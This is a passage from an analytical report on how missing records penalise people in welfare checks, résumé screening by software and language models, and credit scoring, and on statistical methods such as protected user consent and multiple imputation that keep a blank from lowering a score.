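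The government appealed the judgment, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the campaigners' argument that the databases wrongly exclude 33 percent of people and that officials reject 99 percent of appeals. These figures come from one side of the case, but one would expect a very high rejection rate if appeals cannot bring in new facts. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

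### The case for checking records

South Africa's Treasury argued in the High Court that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments, and that nothing proves people's income as reliably as checking their bank accounts. Twala accepted the need for safeguards but found that the government was using these to exclude eligible people and save money.

Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports the Treasury's warning that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. But much of any saving comes from not paying people who qualify. The government has estimated that 18.3 million people are in the age group and below the income limit. Paying all of them 370 rand a month would cost about 81 billion rand a year, compared with about 36 billion for the present 8 million. The true gap is smaller because not everyone eligible would apply,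 but stopping fraud would account for little of it.

Better evidence for record checks comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar evaluated biometric smartcards for paying pensions and wages from a public jobs programme. The government randomized the order in which 158 sub-districts, home to 19 million people, received the cards. Payments under the jobs programme became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, even though the rollout was incomplete. The incomplete rollout may have helped, if people without a working card could still collect their money the old way.

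Record checks can also spare people paperwork. The hotel cleaner keeps Medicaid without filling in a form because the state can find the payroll entry. This takes an investment estimated to average $15 million per state, according to Mondaq's *CMS issues interim final rule imposing Medicaid work requirements for expansion populations*. A state could keep most of this convenience by using matches to approve people and treating a failed match only as a reason to ask the person for information, though deciding what to accept as an answer is harder.

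### Signed statements and sample checks

Agencies could accept signed statements and investigate a random sample. South Africa's regulations let the agency use an applicant's declaration, and Twala's order left that provision in place. American states can accept statements about work until the end of 2027, and after that only from people who have no documents reasonably available.

Suppose an agency cannot match 10,000 claimants to a record, and 9,000 of them are eligible and 1,000 are not. Assume that 60 percent of the eligible people could produce documents, that nobody forges any, and that half of the ineligible people would sign a false statement.

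| What the agency does | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone without a match | 9,000 | 0 |
| Requires documents | 3,600 | 0 |
| Accepts signed statements | 0 | 500 |

Accepting applicants' statements works better here than requiring documents, unless paying one ineligible person is more than 7.2 times as bad as refusing one eligible person. This result depends on how many applicants would lie, and more might lie once they learn that the agency rarely checks.

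Deterring lies with sample checks alone is difficult. Let *b* be the benefit, *a* the chance of an investigation and *F* the fine for a false statement. If investigations always uncover the truth and a liar who is caught loses the benefit, lying has an expected gain of (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *F*. For someone who cares only about money, it stops paying when

*F* > *b* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

With a 5 percent chance of investigation, the fine must exceed 19 times the benefit to deter false claims. For one month of the South African grant that is 7,030 rand, which few recipients could pay. A fine that large could also frighten off honest people who aren't sure how to count a gift or an irregular week of work. Checking 20 percent of claims would lower the minimum fine to four times the benefit, but would cost four times as much.

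A small sample is more useful for measuring the problem. If an agency investigates 400 statements chosen at random and finds that 5 percent are false, the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 percent. Investigators could phone the five households that employ the cash-paid cleaner, a check that would be too expensive to do for every claimant. If false statements turned out to be common for one kind of work, the agency could ask for more evidence only from claimants who do that work.

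Signed statements are less suitable for proving identity, since one person could sign for ten ration cards. A ration shop in Jharkhand would need another fallback when a fingerprint fails, such as a code sent to the household's phone or a neighbour who can vouch for the cardholder.

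## Hiring systems and gaps in work history

Lenders and welfare agencies score people mostly from records that other institutions keep. Job applicants write their own main record, the résumé, so a market trader can list five years of running a stall even though no payroll shows that work. The entry may still not count if the employer's software can't read it or nobody can confirm it.

### How software reads a work history

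Many employers receive applications through an applicant tracking system, a program that stores them and follows each one through the stages of hiring. The software first parses each résumé, splitting the text into fields such as job title, employer and dates. In *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors*, Wright, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2021) similarly turned each job in about 636,000 public résumés from a hiring website into an entry with a title, a description and a date range. They then counted the months between one job and the next and noted each person's longest gap.

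For example, a cook might leave a canteen on 1 March 2019, sell meals from home for cash, and join a hotel on 1 September 2021. If the résumé lists only the two employers, the calculated gap is 30 months. The calculation is a closed-world reading of the résumé because it treats every month without a job entry as a month without work.

Adding the home business to the résumé helps only if the software and the employer can use the entry. Different kinds of work can go uncounted at different stages of hiring.

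| Past work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Selling for cash | There is no employer to name, so a required field stays blank |
| Caring for a relative | The applicant leaves it off, or the software doesn't recognise it as a job |
| Family business | Only a relative can confirm the dates |
| Employer abroad | The software doesn't recognise the company, or takes 03/04/2019 for the wrong month |

The simplest way to use the fields is a fixed filter, which rejects everyone who fails a condition, such as anyone with a gap longer than six months. A ranking model gives the gap a weight, so years of experience can make up for it. That weight depends on the training data. If a model is trained on a company's past hiring decisions, as the one in *Hiring as Exploration* was, it can learn to penalize gaps as the recruiters did.

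A language model can read the whole résumé without sorting it into fields. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, 2026) gives the model a role (career adviser), a list of criteria and a few sample résumés, then has it evaluate new ones. Such a model can recognise "sold 40 meals a day from home" as work, which a search for employer names would miss. It may still rate the cook lower than someone who did the same work at a restaurant.

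### Employers' filters in 2020

The best-known evidence on fixed filters comes from Fuller, Raman and colleagues' *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. In 2020 they surveyed more than 2,250 executives and more than 8,000 "hidden workers" in the United States, Britain and Germany. They defined hidden workers as people who want a job or more hours but whom companies overlook, including carers, immigrants and people without the usual qualifications. They estimated that the United States had more than 27 million of them.

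More than 90 percent of the employers used software for the first round of filtering or ranking. Fuller and colleagues write that most systems exclude people who fail certain criteria, such as having no gap in full-time employment, whatever their other qualifications. Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), an interview about the research, reports that half of American companies had a filter against people who had not worked in the past six months or had an earlier gap of more than six months. Such a filter would reject the cook without anyone reading the application.

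Among employers surveyed, 88 percent agreed that their hiring process rejected qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria, and 94 percent agreed for middle-skill jobs. These answers show that the problem was widespread, but not how many good applicants each company lost.

The survey predates the spread of language models in hiring, so it is better evidence about 2020 than about today. Accenture also contributed staff time, and Fuller was a paid member of one of its programmes. Employers seldom publish their filter settings, so lawsuits over hiring software may be one of the few ways to learn the current ones.

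### When a gap is a missing record

Suppose an employer rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months or without a degree. Three applicants fail, for different reasons.

| What the applicant did | What a complete record would change |
|---|---|
| Stopped paid work for 30 months to raise children | Nothing, because the time away from paid work is real |
| Sold meals for cash for 30 months | The gap would disappear |
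| Worked throughout but never took a degree | Nothing, because there is no degree |

Only the cook faces a missing-record penalty. The employer may be treating the parent and the worker without a degree unfairly too, but better records wouldn't help them. The employer would have to change what it values.

Time spent caring for a relative is harder to classify. Someone who looked after a disabled parent for three years has a real gap in paid employment. But if they apply for a job at a care home, those years are relevant experience that no employer recorded, and ignoring them does create a missing-record penalty.

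A low score can also reflect either a missing record of a degree or a known lack of one. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 language models rate fictional applicants for an operations manager job. All the applicants had the same experience, skills and performance ratings, and the prompt stated whether each one had a degree. Having a degree raised the rating by an average of 2.13 points out of 100, and all 18 models favoured degree holders. Because the prompt stated who had no degree, the lower ratings do not reflect a missing record, though it is reasonable to ask why a degree should matter for someone who already meets every essential requirement. A lower rating would reflect a missing record if the applicant had a degree from a university that had since closed, and the model took the lack of a certificate to mean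 that there was no degree.

Chupilkin's prompt also listed "no unexplained employment gaps" among every applicant's strengths. Because all applicants shared this strength, the study can't show how models treat gaps, but it does show how easily an employer can end up asking a model to reward an unbroken work record.

### How employers respond to gaps

Researchers test employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ in one respect and counting the callbacks, or invitations to the next stage. In a 2018 experiment by Weisshaar, employed parents received about 1.8 times as many callbacks as parents who had lost their jobs, and about three times as many as parents who had left work to look after their children. *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, by Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, reports these figures and tests a way to reduce this disadvantage.

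Between October 2019 and March 2020, researchers sent 9,022 applications to British employers in eight sectors. The applicant was always "Sarah Smith", a mother with nine years of experience in two jobs. Some versions of the résumé gave the dates of each job, while another gave only the number of years, such as "5 years", which hid any gap.

| Résumé | Callback rate compared with the version without dates |
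|---|---|
| Dates, still employed | 2.9 points lower |
| Dates, 2.5-year gap, no reason given | 4.9 points lower |
| Dates, 2.5-year gap to look after children | 5.0 points lower |

Explaining the gap did not help, although careers advisers often recommend it. The résumé without dates did better than even the one with an unbroken record, so hiding the gap can't be the whole reason. Kristal and colleagues think that leaving out dates draws attention to experience. In a later online test, people who had seen the version without dates remembered the applicant's 10 years of experience as 9.4 on average, compared with 8.4 for people who had seen dates.

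The experiment is weaker evidence that gaps themselves reduce callbacks. The callback rate for résumés with gaps was about 2 percentage points lower than for the one without, but the reported standard errors imply a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The cover letters also differed. The one for the unbroken record mentioned a current job, while the one for the version without dates did not mention current employment. In the online tests, which had no cover letter, the new format still scored higher, but only by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

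*Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps*, an American survey experiment, found a clearer penalty. Respondents chose fictional applicants who had worked throughout the Covid-19 pandemic 38.5 percent of the time, and those who had been out of work 31 to 32 percent of the time. It made almost no difference whether the applicant had lost a job or stopped work to supervise a child's online schooling. The respondents were ordinary adults, so recruiters might have chosen differently.

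Leaving out dates is an unusual remedy because it deliberately creates a blank. Employers in the British experiment did not seem to penalise applicants for the blank, but that could change if the format became popular mainly among people with gaps. Applicants with unbroken records would then have a reason to list dates, and employers would learn to distrust anyone who left them out, much as Grossman's buyers distrust an unlabelled box of apples. Kristal and colleagues suggest that employers could ask every applicant for the number of years worked in each job instead of dates, which would prevent this.

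Software could be a bigger obstacle. An online form may refuse an application without start and end dates. A program that calculates experience from those dates, as Wright and colleagues' did, might credit the applicant with none. The experiment measured callbacks from employers and did not examine how their software handled the new format.

### Do gaps predict poor work?

Employers have several reasons to be wary of a gap. Skills can go out of date, and Fuller and colleagues accept that people out of work may not learn the new technologies employers use. Other companies may already have interviewed the applicant and found a problem, an idea that Oberholzer-Gee called "rational herding" in a 2008 experiment. An employer may also worry that someone who left work once will leave again. Filtering out applicants with gaps is also an easy way to shorten a list of hundreds.

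The first three reasons concern people who really were out of work. The cook kept cooking for those 30 months and wasn't applying for jobs, so no skills faded and no other employer turned the cook down. An employer that can't tell the two situations apart may still see the gap as a warning, but it should be a weaker one. Suppose 70 percent of applicants who worked continuously would do the job well, compared with 60 percent of those who were out of work. If 40 of every 100 people with a gap had in fact been working, then

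0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64%

of people with a gap would do the job well. Rejecting all 100 would turn away 64 good workers.

These percentages are invented because real ones are hard to find. Guey, Zhang and colleagues, who studied language models' opinions about work in *BiasLab* (2026), know of no published research on whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. They cite a study by Stewart that linked interrupted careers to wage penalties of up to 31 percent for returning mothers, but wages partly reflect how employers view gaps. Promotions also partly reflect employers' views. Wright and colleagues found that people with longer gaps were slightly less likely to hold a senior job, though this link was much weaker than the one between total experience and holding a senior job.

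Some evidence points the other way. Companies that deliberately hired hidden workers told Fuller and colleagues that these employees did better than their peers on productivity, attendance and four other measures. Those companies had chosen their recruits carefully and were judging their own decision, so this isn't a fair test either. Employers that reject every applicant with a gap can't supply better data, because they never see how those applicants would have performed (the selective-labels problem).

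### Opinions and decisions of language models

If language models applied their stated views, applicants with gaps in their work history would have little to fear from them. Guey and colleagues asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed that a candidate with a gap "performs as well on the job" as one without. They also presented the opposite claim, to detect models that agree with any statement. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour people with gaps, the models' averages ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B tended to disagree that people with gaps perform worse, but on average they also disagreed slightly that such people perform as well.

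A model can generate statements supporting fairness in general and still mark down a particular CV. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models' hiring decisions. They took anonymised CVs of Java developers and HR managers and added a one-line note to some, mentioning 14 months of family care, 12 months of unemployment after a layoff, or 12 months of recovery from illness. A committee of language-model agents screened each candidate, and a second committee made the final choice. In each run, the same model played every member.

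| Change in hiring rate when the CV had a gap (percentage points) | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Java developer, family care | −3.6 | +1.2 |
| Java developer, illness | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Java developer, layoff | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| HR manager, family care | +0.5 | +5.1 |
| HR manager, illness | +0.5 | +3.7 |
| HR manager, layoff | −1.1 | +3.2 |

A third model, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, generally hired people with gaps slightly more often for these two jobs. Zhao and colleagues describe the differences in hiring as small. That is true on average, but under GPT-5.4-mini the hiring rate for laid-off Java developers dropped by six points. With about 1,500 applications in each group, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

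They put more weight on the written assessments that each agent made before the discussion. GPT-5.4-mini's agents flagged gap-related concerns in 94 percent of cases with a gap and 32 percent of cases without one. Part of this difference is expected because only the CVs with a gap contained a note to comment on. In the study's follow-up tests, the unmodified committees hired about 93 percent of candidates, so an applicant could be hired despite a few doubts. At a company that rejects most people on the résumé alone, losing a few points over such concerns could decide the outcome.

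The notes also gave the models each person's reason for stopping work. The study therefore directly tested known periods without work and did not cover the cook's situation.

### A test closer to the cook's problem

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a missing record. The researchers work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace where clients can see each freelancer's past projects and ratings on the site. They created 10,800 fictional profiles of software developers and paired each one with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Malt uses, then estimated each developer's chance of getting the work on a 10-point scale. Because the profiles covered every combination of traits, the researchers could isolate the effect of each trait.

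| Difference from a strong profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client wants | −2.25 |
| No projects, ratings or badge on the site | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| One past project on the site | −0.56 |

Having no history on Malt lowered a person's score more than having the wrong skills. A developer who joined after nine years at a bank might have a profile that shows that experience but no client ratings. The zero for past projects is accurate, but it doesn't reflect how well the person worked elsewhere. Completing a single project roughly halved the drop in score, though a newcomer might struggle to get one if clients relied on these scores.

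Some or all of the model's penalty for developers without a history may have been justified. Hoffmann and colleagues could not tell how much, because they had no data on how well newcomers complete their projects. They also tested an older model, on one website. A developer with nine years at a named bank is in a stronger position than someone who worked for cash, so the result may understate the penalty the cook would face.

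### The same experience in different words

People with unusual work histories often have to describe them in their own words, and the wording can change a model's decision. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five ways without changing the skills or experience. One version turned bullet points into paragraphs, and another imitated the errors that appear when software extracts text from a document.

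Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores to rank pairs of candidates. Rewriting changed 28.5 to 45.6 percent of these comparisons, depending on the model. The best model ranked the stronger candidate first in 78 percent of the pairs where one was better, but rewriting changed 30 percent of its decisions. For one model, extraction errors caused more reversals than any other change, at 47 percent.

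These figures overstate the harm somewhat. About a fifth of the comparisons involved equally qualified candidates, for whom neither order is wrong, and some reversals corrected an earlier mistake. The largest model had only about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the study did not test the effect of a gap in work history. Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found related problems. Many of the models they tested did not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate, and models did not reliably decline to choose when two candidates were equally qualified.

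A model's score for the cook could therefore depend on whether the home business appears as a dated job entry or as a sentence in the introduction. An employer could check by submitting both versions and comparing the scores.

### What hiring studies have not measured

The evidence on missing records is thinner in hiring than in credit or welfare. Researchers can compare a credit score with later repayments, and the reporters who rebuilt Kenya's formula could compare its predictions with what households had spent. Hiring studies mostly measure callbacks and scores, which show how employers and models treat applicants but not which applicants would have done the job well.

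The experiments described here also focus on people who were out of work or new to a website. None compares applicants whose past employers can be contacted with applicants whose past employers can't be traced. Researchers could test this by sending out three versions of the cook's résumé with the same dates and duties. In the first, the cook worked at a restaurant that is still open, in the second at one that has closed, and in the third from home for cash. The drop in callbacks or scores from the first version to each of the others would measure the missing-record penalty. To find out whether any of that drop was justified, an employer would have to hire people from all three groups and compare their work.

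## Training methods that stop a blank from lowering a score

A lender can make its model more accurate on average by using data on how people without records have repaid, but doing so lowers the market trader's score. In the first city, applicants without a file default at 10.8 percent, so an accurate model gives the trader a risk of 10.8 percent, even though cash workers default at only 6 percent. Several training methods keep the blank from counting against the trader, though they usually make the model somewhat less accurate.

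### Two predictions for the same person

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two probabilities that a model can aim for:

- P(outcome | known facts, which facts are missing)
- P(outcome | known facts)

Their example is a hospital model that estimates the chance of a serious brain injury, partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with this injury often can't report their medicines, so a blank is a warning sign. The hospital should use it, because a patient who can't speak may need help sooner. But a lender that uses a blank in the same way penalizes the person whose record is incomplete.

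The probability that uses the blanks and the one that ignores them are equal if, among people with the same known facts, the pattern of blanks does not help predict the outcome. Otherwise a model can get only one of them right. Catoire and colleagues note that a model can learn the probability that uses the blanks whatever caused them, but the one that ignores them may be impossible to learn if values are missing not at random. A lender therefore needs stronger assumptions to protect people with blanks than to penalise them accurately.

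Suppose 5,000 applicants have the same base features, the inputs available for everyone who is scored. The 4,000 with records default at 6 percent and the 1,000 without default at 10.8 percent, so the lender should expect 240 + 108 = 348 defaults, or 6.96 percent of the total. For an applicant without records, the probability of default is 10.8 percent if the blank is taken into account and 6.96 percent if it is ignored.

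### Protected user consent

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, propose a rule for people who decline to share optional data. They imagine a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. Some customers refuse it for the sake of privacy. They can accept a less accurate premium, but they don't want a higher one because they refused. Under the rule, called protected user consent, the model makes its prediction as follows:

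f(b, no value) = E[Y | b]

f(b, z) = E[Y | b, value shared, Z = z]

Here Y is the outcome, b is the set of base features, and z is the optional value. If z is present, the model predicts Y from both b and z. If z is missing, it predicts the average Y for everyone with the same b, including people who shared z.

In one example, three customers in New South Wales have the same basic plan. Two gave the insurer a fitness score and cost it $3,000 and $5,000. The third gave no score and cost $64,000. A model trained in the usual way would predict $64,000 for the next such customer who gives no score. The protected model would predict $24,000, the average of all three.

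Leemann and colleagues proved that this rule is the most accurate one possible under two restrictions. The prediction for people who don't share data may depend only on base features, and it may not be more accurate for them than the best model that uses base features alone and is fitted to the whole population. Accuracy is capped because a model could beat the cap only by learning something particular to people who withhold data. The researchers also proved that the rule's average error is never higher than that of a model that ignores the optional data, so a lender that follows the rule still gains from the data people choose to share.

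A lender can apply the rule with ordinary software by changing the training data:

1. Find every past borrower whose optional value is on file.
2. Add a copy of that borrower's row, with the same base features and the same repayment outcome, and delete the optional value from the copy.
3. Leave the rows with real blanks as they are.
4. Train any standard model on the enlarged table.

In the lending example, 240 of the 4,000 copies are defaults, as are 108 of the 1,000 rows with real blanks. The model therefore learns a default rate of 6.96 percent across all 5,000 rows with a blank.

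The number of copies doubles with each optional value a person shared, so someone who shared three needs eight versions of their row. Leemann and colleagues avoid making all these copies by drawing rows at random, with a weight that doubles for each optional value shared, and then deleting each of those values with a 50 percent chance. Their guarantee weakens with each added optional input, which doubles the bound on the error. The method probably suits a lender with five optional inputs better than one with 200.

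They tested it on eight datasets, comparing three models' predictions for people with a blank. The table shows five of the datasets. The first four rows give the share of favourable predictions, and the last gives average predicted income as a percentage of the first column's figure.

| Dataset | Base features only | All features, no protection | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants in Florida) | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
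| Diabetes | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Horse colic | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Water treatment | 87.1% | 84.5% | 87.4% |
| Income | 100% | 81.2% | 101.2% |

Their headline finding, that withholding data can make a prediction almost 20 percent worse than a person's base features justify, comes from the last row. But they created the blanks themselves in six of the eight datasets, including the one in that row, and made the chance of a blank depend on the hidden value, which built in much of the effect. Only the horse colic and water treatment data had real blanks, and the difference for water treatment was within the margin of error. The experiments show that the method removes a penalty when there is one, but not how large the penalty is for real loan applicants.

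Protection reduced accuracy more in some tests than in others. In one COMPAS test, people withheld a single input whenever sharing it would have hurt them. The protected model was wrong 40.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for the unprotected model and 42.9 percent for a model without that input. In another test, with five optional COMPAS inputs, the error rates were nearly the same, at 37.2 percent with protection and 36.9 percent without it.

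### Who pays for the protection

The protected model gives each of the 1,000 applicants without records a risk of 6.96 percent, so the lender expects about 70 defaults but gets 108. At $12 interest on each $100 loan, it expects to earn $4,205 from these applicants but loses $96. Refusing all 1,000 would have earned nothing, so protection costs this lender only $96 compared with refusal. It would cost much more if people without records defaulted at 20 percent.

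A lender that sets interest by risk has to recover the shortfall from someone. Before other costs, it breaks even overall if both groups pay an average rate of 7.5 percent.

| Group | Rate that covers their own defaults | Rate under protection | Effect on the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people with records | 6.4% | 7.5% | +$4,127 |
| 800 cash workers without records | 6.4% | 7.5% | +$826 |
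| 200 former defaulters without records | 42.9% | 7.5% | −$4,953 |

Without protection, everyone without a record would pay 12.1 percent. The rule therefore removes most of cash workers' overpayment, though they still pay slightly too much. The former defaulters receive the whole subsidy, and people with records pay for most of it.

A rival that uses the blank in its scoring could lure away people with records by offering them 6.4 percent. The lender following the rule would be left with the 1,000 people without records, on whom it loses money at 7.5 percent. A single lender may therefore find the rule hard to keep, but a rule covering every lender would avoid this problem.

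The shortfall also grows if people can see in advance how sharing would affect them. Suppose records show that half of the 4,000 have a risk of 3 percent and half have a risk of 9 percent. The riskier half will hide their records to get the 6.96 percent estimate. The lender then expects 269 defaults and gets 348, a gap of 79 instead of 38. Leemann and colleagues proved that their rule is still the most accurate choice here, provided the lender must give people who don't share the base-feature prediction. A lender could even automatically ignore an optional value whenever it would hurt the applicant, so that sharing could only help.

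Leemann and colleagues also considered the opposite guarantee, that nobody should ever gain by withholding data. To guarantee this, a model would have to treat every blank as the worst possible value, just as Grossman's apple buyers assume the worst about an unlabelled box. The researchers rejected this guarantee because it would in effect force people to share.

### People with nothing to show

Protected user consent was designed for people who could share data but choose not to. The trader has no record to share, and the rule gives the trader only part of the benefit a record would. Suppose a full record of the trader's conduct would have led to a risk estimate of 2 percent. Under the rule, the estimate is still the average, 6.96 percent, because the model no longer uses the blank against the trader but has no data on the trader's loans. Someone who withheld a good record could lower their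 estimate by sharing it.

The reasons for protecting the two groups also differ. Privacy is a reason to protect anyone who declines to share, including a former defaulter. The trader's complaint is that the score is wrong, and former defaulters can't say the same about a high risk estimate. A lender concerned mainly with the trader would do better to pay for a check that separates the two groups, if it can find one.

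The rule doesn't always help people with blanks, either. In the second city, most people without files are cash workers. People without files there default at 6.9 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for everyone, so ignoring the blank slightly raises their estimated default rate.

It also needs repayment data on people without records, which a lender that has always refused them won't have. All of that lender's training rows with blanks would be copied from borrowers with records, so the model would learn a 6 percent risk for blanks. That happens to be right for cash workers but is far too low for former defaulters.

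### When base features bring the penalty back

The calculation so far assumes that base features don't reveal who lacks a record. Now suppose the application form includes occupation, and 900 of the 1,000 people without records work in the market, along with 100 of the 4,000 people with records. Within each group, the default rate is the same in every occupation.

| | People | Expected defaults | Prediction for someone with a blank |
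|---|---|---|---|
| Market workers | 1,000 | 103 | 10.3% |
| Everyone else | 4,000 | 245 | 6.1% |

The protected model now estimates the trader's risk at 10.3 percent, almost as high as the 10.8 percent it was supposed to prevent. It follows the rule exactly, since it predicts the average for people with the same base features. Address, age or type of phone could have the same effect.

A lender can test whether the base features reveal who has a blank by training a second model to predict blanks from those features alone. If the predictions are accurate, the base features can stand in for the blank. The lender could then remove occupation, but it would lose whatever occupation shows about seasonal income. Regulators sometimes decide which features are allowed. Leemann and colleagues note that American rules let only five factors affect a health insurance premium: location, age, tobacco use,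 plan category and whether the plan covers dependants.

### Multiple imputation

A lender can also fill in the blank without telling the model that it did so. Multiple imputation fills each blank several times, to reflect how uncertain the guess is:

1. Fit a model that predicts each incomplete input from the other inputs.
2. Replace each blank with a random draw from the plausible values, instead of the single best guess.
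3. Repeat this to produce several complete tables.
4. Train a scoring model on each table.
5. Score a new applicant with each model, using a fresh draw for their blanks, and average the results.

Suppose similar traders suggest that the trader is equally likely to have paid on time in 60, 45 or 15 of the past 60 months, and that the risks at those values are 2, 4 and 18 percent. The average risk is 8 percent. Filling in the average of 40 months might give a risk of only 5 percent, because risk rises steeply as on-time months become few. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (Muller, Scornet and Josse, 2025) shows the same distortion in logistic regression, a common formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

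According to Catoire and colleagues, multiple imputation aims to estimate a probability without taking into account which facts are missing. For someone with a blank, protected user consent predicts the same probability. But multiple imputation estimates it by guessing the hidden values, which works only if they are missing at random. In the earlier example of 500 traders, it would fill in values that average $360 even if the true average was $274, making the traders look safer to a lender than they are. For a welfare agency, the same mistake would make poor households look too rich to qualify for help.

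Multiple imputation is also awkward to use when scoring applicants. Standard software works on a whole table, but a lender has to score one applicant at a time, so it must save the imputation models it built during training.

The protection disappears if the analyst adds missing-value indicators afterwards, since the model can then use the blank again. Muller and colleagues found that adding them after imputation often made predictions worse on the real datasets they tested. In such data, ignoring the blanks doesn't reduce accuracy, so analysts can check each dataset to see whether accuracy and protection conflict.

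### A separate model for each pattern

A lender can also group past borrowers by which inputs they are missing and train a separate model on each group, without filling in any blanks. For example, one model handles people with both a bureau file and phone records, and another handles people with phone records only.

Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing records can help a trader who has some records. A single formula gives a year of mobile money takings the same weight for everyone, but a model trained only on people without bureau files may give takings more weight if they predict repayment especially well for that group. This doesn't help a trader with no records, because the model for that group will still predict 10.8 percent. Pattern models use the blanks as information when estimating the probability, so they make the penalty more accurate but don't remove it.

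Muller and colleagues proved that fitting a separate logistic model to each pattern of missing values comes within 4 percentage points of the best possible predictions if the inputs follow bell curves within each pattern, even when values are missing not at random. In their simulations, which used five inputs and up to 50,000 training cases, separate models were the only method whose errors seemed to be approaching zero when values were missing not at random. Filling blanks with the average and adding missing-value indicators gave a misclassification rate about 2 percentage points higher overall, but about 5 points higher in two of the patterns. A lender that checks only overall accuracy could miss this, and a pattern may correspond to a particular group, such as people who work for cash.

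The approach needs many past borrowers in each pattern. Thirty-six inputs allow 68 billion possible patterns, though the real dataset with 36 inputs that Muller and colleagues examined contained only nine. In 18 of their 20 real datasets, the ten most common patterns covered over 80 percent of the rows. The remaining patterns can have very few rows. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) found 16 patterns in a set of health records, with between 1 and 243 patients in each, and one patient is too few to fit a useful model.

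*Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values* (Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson, 2022) handles patterns of missing data that few people have by letting the models for different patterns share weights. Training penalises differences between these models' weights, so a pattern gets its own weight for an input only if the data support it strongly enough. People with rare patterns are then scored mostly by the shared formula, which is another form of shrinkage.

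### Limits on the missing indicator

A lender could keep a missing indicator but ban negative weights on it, so that marking a record as missing can raise a score but never lower it. The effect depends on the value the lender fills in for blanks. On the scorecard that counts on-time months, the indicator's weight was −40 when the lender filled blanks with the average. The ban raises that weight to zero, and the trader's score rises from 550 to 590. When the lender filled blanks with zero, the weight was +50, so the ban has no effect.

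A better limit applies to the number of on-time months that a blank stands for, which was 25 under Feng and colleagues' reading of the indicator. The lender can set a floor under that number:

indicator's weight (with blanks filled as zero) ÷ weight per month ≥ 45

When the lender retrains the model under this limit, the other weights change to compensate. In the simplest version of the lending example, the model has only a starting value and an indicator for having no record. If the indicator isn't allowed to raise the predicted risk, the closest fit predicts a risk of 6.96 percent for everyone.

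| Training method | Risk without records | Average risk with records | Defaults the lender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator without a limit | 10.8% | 6% | 348 |
| Protected user consent | 6.96% | 6% | 310 |
| Indicator with a limit | 6.96% | 6.96% | 348 |

The limit overstates the risk of people with records, which makes the predicted total correct and lets the lender plan for its losses. Protected user consent keeps the predictions for those people accurate but leaves the total too low. The limit also works in only one direction, so in the second city, where a blank is a mildly good sign, people without files would keep their lower risk estimate.

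Training may also undo this protection by shifting the blocked penalty onto a base feature such as occupation. In boosted trees, each question already has a default branch for blanks, so limiting a separate indicator would not stop those branches from lowering the trader's score.

### Filling blanks before a fairness method

Fairness methods are algorithms that adjust a model so that groups such as men and women have similar error rates. Most require complete data, so analysts usually fill in the blanks first. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) identifies three problems this can cause.

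Filled-in values can be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose traders account for 80 percent of the missing incomes and average $300 a month, while clerks account for 20 percent and average $500. If a lender fills every blank with the same number, $340 gives the smallest average squared error. That is $40 too high for the average trader and $160 too low for the average clerk. If the lender instead used the average of the recorded incomes, the larger error would fall on traders, because most recorded incomes belong to clerks.

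The lender may also fill blanks differently from the model's developer. If the developer filled them with 45 on-time months and the lender uses its own customers' average of 30, everyone with a blank loses 30 points. The trader drops from 590 to 560 and fails, although neither company changed the formula.

Jeong and colleagues proved that no way of filling blanks suits every model. For some data, none of the filled values that let one type of model be both fair and accurate do so for another type. An analyst who fills in the data before choosing the model may therefore have already ruled out a fair result.

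Their alternative is a set of decision trees that handle blanks much as XGBoost does, except that training minimises

error + λ × gap between groups

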